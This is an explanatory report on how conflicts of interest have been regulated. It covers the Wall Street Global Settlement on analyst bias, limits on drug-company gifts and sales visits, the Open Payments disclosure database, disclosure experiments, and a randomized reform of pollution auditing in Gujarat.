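New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, began investigating Merrill Lynch and its internet analyst Henry Blodget in 2001. The SEC and other regulators then joined a wider investigation. Ten banks settled in April 2003, and two more settled on much the same terms in 2004. These agreements are together known as the Global Settlement.

The banks paid about $1.5 billion, according to *The Global Settlement, All-Star Analyst Departures And Their Impact*. Penalties and surrendered profits made up $942 million, and the rest paid for independent research ($460 million) and investor education ($85 million). The banks neither admitted nor denied guilt, and regulators fined and disciplined only two analysts, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Do the Wall Street Settlements Sell Some Investors Short?*

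The changes to how the banks worked mattered more for the future than the money. The banks had to put analysts and bankers in physically separate departments. They could not base an analyst's pay, directly or indirectly, on banking revenue or on bankers' opinions of her. Bankers lost their say over the research budget and which companies analysts covered. The banks had to build a firewall between the two departments, with a few exceptions. For example, an analyst and a banker could discuss the merits of a proposed deal if a chaperone from the bank's legal or compliance staff was present.

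The settlement also required the banks to give customers research from independent firms. For most of the banks, this requirement ended in July 2009. Each bank also had to hire an independent monitor to check its compliance procedures.

Meanwhile the industry's own regulators, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) and the New York Stock Exchange, wrote rules on the same conflict for all their member firms. The SEC approved the first version in May 2002 and stricter ones in 2003 and 2005.

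| Link between research and banking | The twelve sanctioned banks | Industry-wide rules |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts' pay | No connection with banking revenue, direct or indirect | No pay for specific banking deals |
| Bankers' say over coverage | None | Not expressly banned |
| Analysts pitching for business | Banned | Banned from 2003 |
| Physical separation | Required | Not required |
| Bankers seeing draft research | Banned | Allowed, to check facts |
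| Retaliation for unfavourable research | No specific term | Banned from 2003 |
| Independent research for customers | Required until 2009 in most cases | Not required |

The industry-wide rules were stricter in a few other respects, such as their limits on analysts' personal trading, but they left bankers more ways to influence analysts.

### Recommendations before and after

*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) compared recommendations from before and after September 2002. In the earlier period, analysts whose firms had recently sold a company's securities were more likely than other analysts to rate the company a buy. Afterwards they were no more likely to do so, but they were still reluctant to issue negative ratings. An earlier version, by Wang and Kadan, concluded that the new rules had "partially achieved their goal".

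Many firms also replaced their five-level rating scales with three-level ones. Researchers usually judge how informative a rating is by how much the share price moves when it comes out. Positive ratings became rarer and more informative, while neutral and negative ratings became more common and less informative. Overall, recommendations became less informative. This may be partly because investors could read a "hold" as a warning when analysts avoided "sell", but no longer could once analysts used "hold" more freely.

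The general fall in analysts' optimism is weak evidence that the rules worked. In Barber's study, the share of buy ratings began to decline in mid-2000, nearly two years before the first rule, and by June 2003 the ratio of buys to sells had fallen to 3 to 1. Share prices had also collapsed, so analysts could hardly have kept their earlier ratings. However, buy ratings fell more sharply at the settlement banks than elsewhere after the NASD's rule took effect.

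Comparing affiliated with unaffiliated analysts gives better evidence because both groups went through the same crash. But the settlement and the industry-wide rules came within about a year of each other, so Kadan and colleagues could measure only their combined effect.

### Sanctioned banks and the others

*Investment banking relationships and analyst affiliation bias* (Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller, 2017) separated the effect of the sanctions from that of the industry-wide rules by comparing the twelve sanctioned banks with banks subject only to the rules. It measured affiliation bias from 1998 to 2009, meaning the extra optimism of analysts whose employer does investment banking business with the company they rate.

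The measure was the relative recommendation, an analyst's rating minus the median rating among all analysts covering the stock. Suppose five analysts rate a company 5, 4, 4, 3 and 3 on a scale where 5 is a strong buy. The median is 4, so the most optimistic analyst has a relative recommendation of +1. If a market slump makes all five lower their ratings by one point, hers is still +1, so the measure removes any change in mood that all the analysts share.

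They also counted more kinds of business than earlier studies, which had focused on share sales. They classed an analyst as affiliated if her bank had sold the company's shares or bonds or advised it on a merger. A narrower definition would have put some conflicted analysts in the comparison group and made the bias look smaller.

The researchers could then use a difference-in-differences design to compare how the gap in optimism between affiliated and unaffiliated analysts changed after the settlement at each kind of bank. Both kinds of bank showed clear bias before the settlement, according to Larocque's summary, *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias*. Afterwards, bias fell by as much as 81% at the sanctioned banks. That figure is the largest of several estimates, and it does not subtract any change elsewhere. Affiliated analysts at the other banks remained strongly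 biased, giving more positive ratings and fewer negative ones than unaffiliated analysts did. The move to three-level scales did not explain these results.

Bias at the sanctioned banks continued to shrink and had disappeared by the end of the period. The bias that remained just after the settlement seemed to come from analysts the banks had employed before it, and it faded as new analysts, who showed no bias, replaced them. At the other banks, both old and new analysts were biased throughout.

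Two of the sanctioned banks, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, disappeared in 2008, so the final years of data probably rest on fewer banks.

### Punishment and written rules

Corwin and colleagues think punishment explains the contrast. Banks in the settlement had just paid large penalties, and their analysts' conduct had been widely reported, so they had good reason to expect that more biased research would be expensive. The other banks were subject to new rules but had not been penalized under the old ones. Larocque concludes that the industry-wide rule changes were "largely ineffective" at reducing bankers' influence at large banks outside the settlement.

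However, the sanctioned banks were fined and also had to follow stricter written rules on pay, contact and coverage, with a monitor to check them. The study shows that this whole package worked much better than the industry-wide rules alone. It doesn't show which part made the difference, because no bank was only fined or only ordered to follow the stricter rules.

The difference between old and new analysts helps a little in explaining why the bias fell. Both groups worked under the same firewall and pay rules, so if those had been enough, the older analysts' bias should have disappeared as quickly as the new analysts' did. Larocque suggests that the banks changed their culture, hiring or training. The older analysts may also have had friendships with company executives, or been embarrassed to downgrade stocks they had praised for years. New analysts had no such history, but that can't be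 the whole explanation, because new analysts at the other banks had none either and were still biased. So something about working at a sanctioned bank after 2003 made a difference.

Regulators did not choose the twelve banks at random. Famous banks may have had more to lose from another scandal, so smaller banks might have responded less to the same terms. But SEC staff told GAO that some other firms had voluntarily followed the settlement's terms. If their analysts became less biased as a result, the comparison understates the settlement's effect.

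Inspection records are much more favorable to the industry-wide rules. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which took over from the NASD in 2007, told GAO that it and its predecessors had checked compliance with the rules in 791 routine examinations between 2005 and 2010. Examiners found deficiencies in 309, most of them minor, and referred only 38 for discipline. FINRA officials and SEC staff cited the examinations as evidence that the rules were effective. But Corwin and colleagues found strong bias at the unsanctioned banks over much of the same period.

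Both can be true because the examiners measured compliance, not bias. A firm could stop paying analysts for specific deals and still base their bonuses on its total profits, much of which might come from banking. Several people GAO interviewed pointed out that this incentive remained under the settlement. A consumer group told GAO that only banning firms from doing both kinds of business would remove it.

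### Evidence from other countries and other studies

The stock market crash affected many countries, but the settlement directly affected only the US. Wu, Wilson and Wu, in *Was the Global Settlement Effective in Mitigating Systematic Bias*, compared analysts in the US with those elsewhere. They studied affiliated analysts, whose employer was advising the company they covered on a merger. Over the 180 days around a merger announcement, these analysts' extra optimism fell significantly more in the US than in other countries. The evidence for the 90 days before the announcement was mixed.

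A worldwide change in analysts' mood is therefore unlikely to explain the American improvement. This evidence can't separate the effects of the settlement from those of the industry-wide rules, since both were American, but the comparison between banks does. The mixed result is less reassuring because the weeks before an announcement include time when a bank may still be trying to win or keep the work, which gives its analysts a strong incentive to flatter the company.

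GAO reviewed ten studies from 2005 onwards. Six measured analysts' optimism, and five of those found fewer positive ratings after the reforms, more negative ones, or both. One of the five, by Guan, Lu and Wong, compared ratings of the same stocks between 1998 and 2007 and found that analysts at the settlement banks became less optimistic than other analysts, with fewer favourable ratings and more unfavourable ones. The sixth study, by Boni, found that analysts at the settlement banks had become more optimistic, but GAO noted that it did not control for differences between analysts.

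A study by Barniv and colleagues in GAO's review provides a better test than a fall in optimism, because it compares analysts' recommendations with their own earnings forecasts. An analyst should recommend shares that are cheap relative to the earnings she forecasts. Before the reforms, analysts on the whole gave better ratings to stocks that looked worse value on their own forecasts. This inverse relationship began to weaken after a 2000 SEC rule stopped companies from giving favoured analysts information early. It reversed after the research rules and the settlement, so analysts' ratings agreed with their forecasts.

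That is good evidence that ratings became more honest. It is much less clear that they became more useful.

| Question | Studies in GAO's review |
|---|---|
| Did following the recommendations become more profitable? | One found that it did, two generally that it did not |
| Did investors find changes in ratings more informative? | One found that they did, three that they found them equally or less informative |
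| Did earnings forecasts improve? | One found less bias, one found lower accuracy at investment banks than elsewhere |

Officials at one investment firm told GAO that research had become more independent "but not necessarily better". Analysts who talked to bankers every day also learned from them, and the firewall cut off that information along with the pressure. The loss of accuracy in the last row (Guan, Lu and Wong) could reflect the lost information or the departure of good analysts.

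### Departures, thinner coverage and top picks

Some top-ranked analysts left the sanctioned banks after the settlement. The banks could no longer reward them for bringing in business, while investment funds, which also employ analysts, did not face the same limits on pay. The banks lost expertise, but the departures may also have helped remove the bias, since it lasted longest among analysts who had worked there before 2003.

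Critics of the settlement say it also left investors with less research. Banking fees used to help pay for research, and a bank that can't use an analyst to win business has less reason to employ one, especially to cover a small company that few investors trade. Uyeda (2025), an SEC commissioner who wanted to end the settlement, wrote in *Statement On The Global Research Analyst Settlement* that it was "not a coincidence" that Wall Street had produced much less research since 2004, particularly on small and medium-sized companies. He gave no data to show that the settlement had caused the decline, and he also mentioned European rules that had complicated how American firms sell research in Europe. Robert Cook, the head of FINRA, also opposed keeping the settlement, but he blamed the decline on "a variety of factors".

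Some of the banks' influence may have moved to a label that few analysts had used before. A three-level rating scale puts many stocks in the top category, so analysts began to mark their favourites as "top picks". Companies whose stocks are top picks are more likely than others to be clients of the analyst's bank, according to *Who Benefits from Analyst "Top Picks"?*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

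But most top picks seem to reflect real conviction. Birru, Gokkaya and colleagues found in *Are Analyst "Top Picks" Informative?* that a portfolio of them earned 17.6% a year more than its risk would predict, and that they outperformed ordinary buy ratings. The bad picks were more often made for strategic reasons, and institutions could tell them from the good ones while small investors could not. Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research* likewise reports that the gains went to institutions. So small investors, whom the settlement was most meant to protect, may have benefited least from the better research.

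Some analysts at sanctioned banks broke the rules. In a 2014 case, banks competed to handle a company's planned first sale of shares to the public, and analysts improperly helped solicit the business. Cook's *Time to Move On* reports that FINRA took action over the offering against several firms inside the settlement and one outside it. One case can't establish how often this happened, but the ban on pitching did not always hold at the sanctioned banks, even a decade after the settlement.

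### The end of the settlement

The settlement allowed later rules to replace its terms, and after five years the banks could ask a court to change what remained. The banks made that request in 2009, with the SEC's agreement, arguing that industry-wide rules now covered most of the same issues.

In March 2010 Judge William Pauley approved all the changes but one. He rejected the banks' request to let analysts and bankers discuss market and industry trends without a chaperone. GAO reports that the court called this change counterintuitive and thought it would undermine the separation. Physical separation, the ban on bankers' input into coverage and the chaperones for talks about deals all stayed in place.

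In 2012 GAO recommended that the SEC formally assess whether to extend the remaining terms to every firm. FINRA officials were reluctant. They told GAO that the terms were a remedy for misconduct, and that imposing them on firms that regulators had never accused of anything, particularly small ones, would be unfair and costly. The argument for extending the terms was that investors deserved the same protection whichever firm had written the research.

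FINRA took a middle course in 2015 when it replaced the NASD's rule with Rule 2241. The rule bars bankers from reviewing draft research, supervising analysts or influencing their pay. Analysts may not solicit banking business, and firms must have information barriers reasonably designed to protect analysts from bankers. But each firm can design its own barriers, and chaperones are optional. The rule applies to more than 250 firms outside the settlement, though firms that do very little banking are exempt from parts of it.

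According to the SEC's *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025), the banks asked the court in June and December 2025 to end the remaining terms, and the SEC consented on 5 December. The court later approved the change.

The banks' best examples involved harmless contact. Under the settlement, a banker couldn't ask an analyst for the dial-in details of a public call, listen silently while an analyst spoke to a company's managers, or tell an analyst that an investor wanted to meet her (Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025)). These restrictions look excessive, but the court could have allowed such contact and kept the chaperones for conversations about deals.

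Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, criticised the decision in the Wall Street Journal later that month. He stressed the loss of the chaperones, warned that analysts might become corrupt again, and gave the 2014 case as an example of what could go wrong at a firm outside the settlement. Cook replied in *Time to Move On* that analysts at firms inside the settlement had done the same thing, and that FINRA had punished both under its ordinary rules. He added that since the settlement, the SEC and FINRA had brought all their research cases under their own rules rather than under the settlement.

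The lack of cases might mean that the settlement was redundant, as Cook thinks, or that the banks took it seriously enough to obey it. Cook runs the organisation that wrote Rule 2241, so he is defending his own regulator's work.

Neither Cook nor Uyeda cited any measurement of affiliation bias under Rule 2241. Corwin and colleagues' data end in 2009 and cover only the weaker earlier rules, which let bankers check the facts in draft reports, so they don't show whether Rule 2241 works. But regulators in 2005 also believed their rules were working, and the study's results suggest they were wrong about the unsanctioned banks.

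Now that the settlement has ended, researchers could compare the formerly sanctioned banks, which lost their special restrictions, with firms that only ever followed the industry-wide rules. If the chaperones and walls were holding bias down, it should return at the formerly sanctioned banks and stay the same at the other firms. If the settlement worked by changing which analysts the banks hired and how they trained them, bias may stay low for years, and researchers who test too early could wrongly conclude that the restrictions were useless.

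FINRA may complicate this comparison by changing the rules for everyone. Its October 2026 agenda includes a plan to streamline the research rules as far as the law allows. FINRA held a roundtable on the subject in January and was still gathering opinions, and it had set no firm date for a proposal.

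## Gift bans, limits on sales visits and public disclosure of payments

Drug companies don't employ the doctors who prescribe their products, so a firewall like the one between stock analysts and bankers can't protect the doctors' judgment. The companies reach doctors mainly through detailing, or sales visits by their representatives. On a typical visit, the representative talks about one or two drugs, hands out free samples and pays for lunch. The lunch gives the doctor a small personal stake, and the talk gives her information the company has chosen. Hospitals have mostly restricted both together, so it is hard to tell which restriction matters more.

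### Hospital and state rules

In 2006 a task force of medical leaders urged academic medical centres, the hospitals linked to medical schools, to ban all gifts and free meals from drug and device companies, according to Community Catalyst, a health advocacy group. Two years later the Association of American Medical Colleges also recommended a ban, arguing that a gift of any value creates a sense of obligation.

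Many centres then adopted rules, which differed widely. The University of California, Davis, forbids its medical staff to accept anything from drug sales representatives, including samples, pens and meals, according to *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it*. Other centres only capped the value of gifts. Some of the strictest centres kept representatives out of patient care areas, made them register and take training, and penalised both representatives and doctors for breaking the rules.

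The share of medical schools with strict policies rose from 10% in 2008 to 27% in 2011, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Conflicts-of-Interest Policies for Academic Medical Centers*. But a written policy does little if staff don't know it, and fewer than half of the clinical researchers interviewed at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco could describe their institution's policy on conflicts.

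A few states passed laws that also covered doctors outside teaching hospitals. Minnesota has capped most gifts at $50 a year since the 1990s. Vermont banned most gifts, including meals, in 2009. Massachusetts introduced a ban that year but relaxed its limits on meals in 2012. Other states required companies only to report what they gave.

France tried to regulate what representatives say during sales visits, with a 2004 charter that requires them to give doctors approved product information. *Association between physicians' interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices*, a 2017 review, reports that the French National Authority for Health found the charter ineffective and hard to supervise. Inspectors can far more easily check whether a representative entered a building than what she said to a doctor in private.

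### Prescribing at 19 medical centres

Larkin, Loewenstein and colleagues (2017) measured how the hospital rules affected prescribing. They studied 2,126 doctors at 19 academic medical centres in California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New York and Pennsylvania that had restricted sales visits by drug companies between 2006 and 2012. The comparison group was 24,593 doctors in the same states who were not subject to such rules but were similar in age, specialty and prescribing habits. The data covered 16.1 million prescriptions in eight drug classes, including cholesterol drugs, antidepressants and sleeping pills.

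Larkin and colleagues measured each drug's market share, meaning its share of all the prescriptions a doctor wrote in that drug class. They used a difference-in-differences comparison with up to three years of data before and after each centre's rule. Because the centres acted at different times, a single national event is less likely to explain the result than if they had all acted on the same day.

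| | Promoted drugs | Unpromoted drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Average market share before the rule | 19.3% | 14.2% |
| Change relative to comparison doctors | −1.67 points | +0.84 points |
| 95% confidence interval | −2.18 to −1.18 | +0.54 to +1.14 |
| Relative change | −8.7% | +5.9% |
| Centres with a significant change | 9 of 19 | 8 of 19 |

The relative changes are the percentage-point changes divided by the starting share, so the drop for promoted drugs is 1.67 / 19.3, or 8.7%. The same calculation gives a 5.9% gain for unpromoted drugs, although NIH's *Prescribing patterns change following direct marketing restrictions* (2017) reports 5.6%. A doctor who writes 1,000 prescriptions a year for cholesterol drugs, 193 of them for one promoted brand, would write about 176 for that brand under the rule. The gain and the loss in the table don't match because each is an average for a single drug. They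 would balance if each class had about two unpromoted drugs for every promoted one.

The effect varied by drug class. Sleeping pills, drugs for acid reflux and drugs for attention deficit disorder showed the largest drops, according to Psychiatric News' *Restrictions on Pharma Detailing Found to Impact Prescribing Patterns* (2017). Diabetes drugs and antipsychotics showed no significant change.

The change in prescribing also varied by policy. Prescribing changed significantly at eight of the eleven centres that had regulated gifts, restricted representatives' access and set up a way to enforce the rules, but at only one of the eight centres that had left out at least one of these measures. If strictness made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. The centres averaged just 112 doctors each, so a centre without a significant result may still have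 had a real effect too small to detect. But small samples wouldn't explain why the drop in prescribing of promoted drugs was also largest at the strictest centres.

Still, the centres chose their own policies. A centre willing to discipline doctors for accepting meals may already have been encouraging generic drugs in other ways, such as through its list of preferred medicines. And since the strict centres adopted all three elements together, the study can't show whether enforcement made the difference or any two elements would have been enough.

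A later review of pain treatment, *Associations between pharmaceutical industry interactions with physicians and chronic nonmalignant pain management*, found a similar pattern. All six of its results on hospital restrictions pointed towards less prescribing, but the reductions were statistically significant mainly where restrictions were comprehensive.

### Medical schools and state gift bans

Some medical schools banned companies from giving gifts to their students. King, Essick and colleagues (2013) tested whether these bans affected how the students prescribed after they qualified, when the rules no longer applied to them. They looked at 14 American schools that had a gift policy by 2004, and compared graduates who had studied under it with earlier graduates of the same schools and with graduates of similar schools over the same years. The data covered prescriptions by 8,602 doctors in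 2008 and 2009.

The study tracked three new psychiatric drugs, none of them a breakthrough. Doctors who had trained under a policy restricting gifts had 56% lower odds of choosing the stimulant lisdexamfetamine over older stimulants, and 75% lower odds of choosing the antipsychotic paliperidone over older ones. For the antidepressant desvenlafaxine, the estimate was for higher odds, but it was not statistically significant. The confidence intervals were wide, ranging from 15% to 93% lower odds for paliperidone. But the reductions were larger among doctors who had spent longer under a policy or trained under a stricter one, as we'd expect if the policies caused them.

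King and Bearman (2017) used 189 million psychiatric prescriptions written between 2005 and 2009 to compare how quickly doctors took up four new drugs in states with different marketing laws. In states that banned gifts, the drugs' market shares were 39% to 83% lower than in states that left marketing unrestricted. Laws that only required disclosure had a significantly smaller effect. *Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice*, a systematic review, rates the study as high quality.

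These effects are much larger than the 8.7% at the medical centres. One likely reason is that a company has to promote a new drug heavily before doctors will try it, whereas many doctors at the 19 centres had been prescribing the same brands for years. States that ban gifts may also have had more sceptical doctors before the bans. Since few states passed such laws, one or two unusual states could strongly affect the estimate.

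### Whether doctors prescribe better without the visits

Prescribing fewer promoted drugs isn't necessarily an improvement. In the study of the 19 centres, more than 95% of the unpromoted drugs were generics, so the shift probably saved patients and insurers money. But Michael Schoenbaum, a co-author, said researchers had not yet assessed whether the policies affected patients' health. A rule that delays the use of a new drug harms patients if the drug is better than the older ones.

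The case for sales visits is that they teach busy doctors about new drugs. In an editorial published with the study, DeJong and Dudley warned that restricting visits without replacing the education they provide has risks, according to Psychiatric News' *Physician Prescribing Changed Following Restrictions on Pharmaceutical Detailing* (2017). They added that the alternatives were largely untested in the United States.

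King and Bearman's results weaken this objection. When a relatively useful new drug appeared in states that banned gifts, doctors learned about it from one another instead. But medical journals may not give doctors a neutral account. Journals had misreported two unsuccessful trials of desvenlafaxine, so a doctor who never met a sales representative could still have thought too highly of the drug.

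Hospitals can also replace sales visits with academic detailing, in which pharmacists or doctors with no product to sell visit prescribers and explain the evidence. *Academic Detailing Interventions and Evidence-Based Prescribing* reviewed 36 studies at low risk of bias and found significant improvement in 36 of 67 prescribing outcomes (54%). The visits worked more often when the educator met doctors one at a time (69% of outcomes, compared with 42% otherwise). Visits alone improved only about a third of outcomes, so independent educators are an imperfect substitute for salespeople.

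The best evidence on prescribing quality comes from a systematic review published in October 2026 by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical research. The review covered 93 studies, 82 of them American. It found that policies limiting contact with industry probably make prescribing more appropriate and may reduce its volume, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Drug company gifts linked to doctors’ prescribing decisions*. Cochrane uses "probably" for findings it holds with moderate confidence and "may" for those it holds with low confidence.

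The review had more evidence on gifts themselves. HealthDay's *Pharma Payments And Gifts Influence Doctors' Prescribing Practices, Review Concludes* (2026) reports that across ten studies of 2.9 million doctors, inappropriate prescribing was more common among those who took gifts or payments. But companies choose which doctors to court, and they have good reason to pick those who already prescribe a lot. The researchers said the studies could not establish cause and effect. Studies of restrictions are less exposed to this problem because a hospital's rule applies to all its doctors.

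### The public payments database

Public disclosure lets companies keep paying doctors but allows other people to judge the payments. The Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010 requires drug and device companies to report almost everything of value they give to doctors and teaching hospitals. Reporting began in August 2013, and the government published the first data in September 2014 in a searchable online database called Open Payments. For 2026, companies must report any payment of at least $13.82, and smaller ones if a recipient's total for the year exceeds $138.13, according to *Data Collection* from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare. Doctors can check their entries and dispute them.

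Researchers use the database to check experts' disclosures and identify those, including guideline authors, who leave payments undeclared. Patients can look up their own doctors. The latest figures, for 2025, appeared in June 2026.

| Reported by companies | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| General payments, such as meals, travel and consulting | $3.33 billion | $3.92 billion | +18% |
| Research payments | $8.52 billion | $9.50 billion | +12% |
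| Ownership and investment interests | $1.34 billion | $1.25 billion | −7% |
| Doctors named | 651,977 | 667,898 | +2% |

The 2025 total was $14.67 billion, in 17.07 million records, according to CMS. PALTmed's *CMS Publishes Program Year 2025 Open Payments Data* gives the breakdown, and CMS (2025) gives the previous year's. The payments have continued despite more than a decade of public disclosure. Quinn Grundy, one of the Cochrane researchers, told HealthDay that just over half of licensed American doctors have accepted a payment.

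Research payments are the largest category and the hardest to interpret. Han (2026), in *Distribution of industry-sponsored research payments to US physician principal investigators*, counted $33.9 billion in research payments linked to lead investigators between 2016 and 2022. Companies sent 78.5% of it through organisations other than the doctors or teaching hospitals. Companies don't have to separate the cost of running a study from the doctor's own pay. If the entry for the cardiologist's trial shows $400,000, a reader can't tell whether she kept $4,000 of it or $100,000.

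### Payments and prescribing after publication

Payments might have risen faster without disclosure, so the rising totals don't show that it failed. *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act* (Cheng, Duan and Zhou, 2024) estimates the law's effect by comparing Massachusetts and Minnesota, each with its neighbouring states, from 2012 to 2019. Those two states already had disclosure laws, so the federal one changed less there. The comparison uses meal and travel payments from AstraZeneca, Eli Lilly, Novartis and Pfizer.

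After the law, the number of doctors receiving meals fell by about 885 more a year in the average state neighbouring Minnesota than in Minnesota, and spending on meals fell by about $47,000 more. The number of doctors receiving meals also fell by about 888 more a year in the average state neighbouring Massachusetts than in Massachusetts, but the difference in spending wasn't significant. Travel payments didn't change significantly in the main analysis.

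The Minnesota comparison is more reliable. Massachusetts had just relaxed its limits on meals, so meals may have become more common there for reasons unrelated to the federal law, which would make its neighbours appear to have cut back by comparison. Each comparison also uses only 16 yearly figures. Legal settlements had already forced these companies to publish their payments before 2013, so the study measures the effect of a fuller, national database, not the effect of making secret payments public for the first time.

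Under a 2007 settlement, five makers of hip and knee implants had to publish their payments to doctors, most of whom were orthopaedic surgeons. A second comparison, *Impact of US industry payment disclosure laws on payments to surgeons* (Rhee, Stanic and Ross, 2020), treated orthopaedic surgeons as already used to disclosure and compared them with other surgeons between 2014 and 2017. Among the other surgeons, the number of payments per surgeon rose by 9% relative to the orthopaedic group, while the median value fell by 8.9%. The researchers had expected payments to these surgeons to shrink.

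Rhee and colleagues' raw figures are less encouraging than their suggestion that transparency may be reducing the potential for undue influence. The median value for the other surgeons rose from about $171 to $188. It fell only relative to the orthopaedic surgeons' median, which rose faster, from about $247 to $301. The data also begin after companies had started reporting, so they would miss any immediate reaction to the law.

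Evidence that disclosure changes prescribing is weaker still. In 2012, Pham-Kanter and two colleagues found that disclosure laws in Maine and West Virginia had a negligible to small effect on doctors' switching from brands to generics, and none on prescription costs. Cheng and colleagues describe the evidence on state laws as mixed, and note that studies linking the federal law to lower prescribing have used only data from after it took effect.

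### Advisers who disclosed and exaggerated

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether disclosure can make advice worse, not just fail to improve it. Loewenstein later co-led the study of the 19 medical centres.

Some participants guessed the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance, and they earned more for accurate guesses. Others, acting as advisers, could examine the jar closely and knew roughly what range its value fell in. Each adviser suggested a figure to a guesser. In one group, advisers earned more when the guess was accurate. In the other two, they earned more when the guess was high, and guessers were told this in only one of those two groups.

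Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average, compared with about $20 when advisers had a hidden conflict and about $24 when the conflict was disclosed. Guessers who knew of the conflict took about $6 off the suggested figure, instead of just over $3. But the advice was $4 higher, so their guesses were still higher and less accurate than those of guessers who hadn't been told. As a result, the guessers earned less with disclosure, while the advisers earned more.

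Cain and colleagues proposed two reasons why disclosing a conflict of interest might make advice more biased. An adviser who expects the listener to discount her advice may exaggerate to compensate. She may also feel morally licensed to be less fair because she has warned the listener. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both mechanisms in further experiments.

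Unlike real advisers, those in the coin-jar experiment had no reputation to protect, no professional code and no fear of punishment, and these differences probably matter. Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation* repeated the jar task in a market where advisers did have reputations. It concluded that mandatory disclosure could still make the problem worse, and might be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

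Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that the experiments favourable to disclosure are often unrealistic, because they make it obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. A patient whose doctor mentions a consulting fee has no such clue, and the doctor probably believes her own advice. The doctor may also pressure the patient without meaning to. In experiments by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain in 2013, disclosure reduced people's trust in the advice but made them feel more obliged to follow it, partly because refusing could look like an accusation. Cain and Banker acknowledge that laboratory results disagree, and that feedback, sanctions and professional norms may limit the harm from disclosure.

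None of this applies directly to Open Payments. A doctor whose payments appear on a government website hasn't personally warned her patients, so she has less reason to feel she has done her duty. Most patients also won't have looked her up before the appointment. The moral licence should therefore be weaker, but so should any protection patients get from knowing about the payments.

In the 2011 experiments, people discounted biased advice more adequately when they saw it side by side with unbiased advice. Patients could get the same benefit from a second opinion, but they rarely ask for one because it takes time and money and might offend their doctor.

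## Changing who picks and pays the inspector

A doctor can do her job without accepting lunch from sales representatives, but an inspector needs to be paid. In many industries, the company she inspects both chooses and pays her. Factories, for example, often hire the firms that check their pollution.

Suppose a factory pays an auditor 24,000 rupees (about $480) a year and may hire her for up to three years in a row. If her first report shows illegal pollution, the factory can hire someone else, and she loses 48,000 rupees over the next two years. Other factories may hear about it and avoid her too. If nobody checks her readings, she can falsify them to avoid these losses without risking a penalty.

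In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Auditors had to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. As safeguards, the court limited each audit team to 15 plants a year and let the board decertify auditors who filed false reports. But the plants still chose and paid the auditors.

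Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Audits sold for 24,000 rupees on average, so many auditors can't have taken all the readings. The board trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them. Industry went to court to have the audits abolished because the board wasn't using them, but the court refused.

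### The Gujarat experiment

The researchers worked with the board to test a different system. They randomly moved 233 small and medium-sized plants to it for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old one.

| Change | How it worked | What it was meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Researchers drew an auditor for each plant, and the plant had to use that auditor | Plants shopping for a lenient auditor |
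| Fixed fee from a central pool | Auditors received 45,000 rupees per audit from money raised for the study | Plants tying payment to the result, and auditors skipping measurements to save money |
| Repeat checks | Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of readings again, without warning, typically about 10 days later | Auditors inventing readings |
| Accuracy pay (2010 only) | The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000 | Careless and dishonest auditors earning as much as careful ones |

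Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors had no warning. The researchers could then compare auditors' readings with independent ones under both systems.

| Share of pollution readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to the repeat checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
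| Gap | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The percentages come from the paper's regression estimates. The gap between the auditors' and the colleges' results measures false "compliant" readings, and it was 23.4 percentage points smaller under the new system, a reduction of 81%. This is a difference-in-differences calculation, but because the groups were assigned at random, it needs weaker assumptions than most of the comparisons in earlier sections.

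Under the old system, auditors tended to report numbers just below the limit. For airborne particles, they reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found only 19% in that range. Auditors reported 7% of plants above the limit, while the colleges found 59%. Under the new system, auditors still reported 39% of plants just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat checks.

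Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 in 2010. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new system than at one under the old. The firms already had the skill to report accurately and did so more often when their income no longer depended on the plant, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

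### What the plants did

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants themselves and found that it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the four economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

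The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 points, which could be due to chance. The rise was small because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution. This fits the way the board punished violations, since a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant was up to 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than 70% when pollution exceeded ten times the limit.

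The size of the reduction is less certain than the change in reporting. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations, which is barely significant. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings were genuine because the same plants had records of violations. They estimated costs of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

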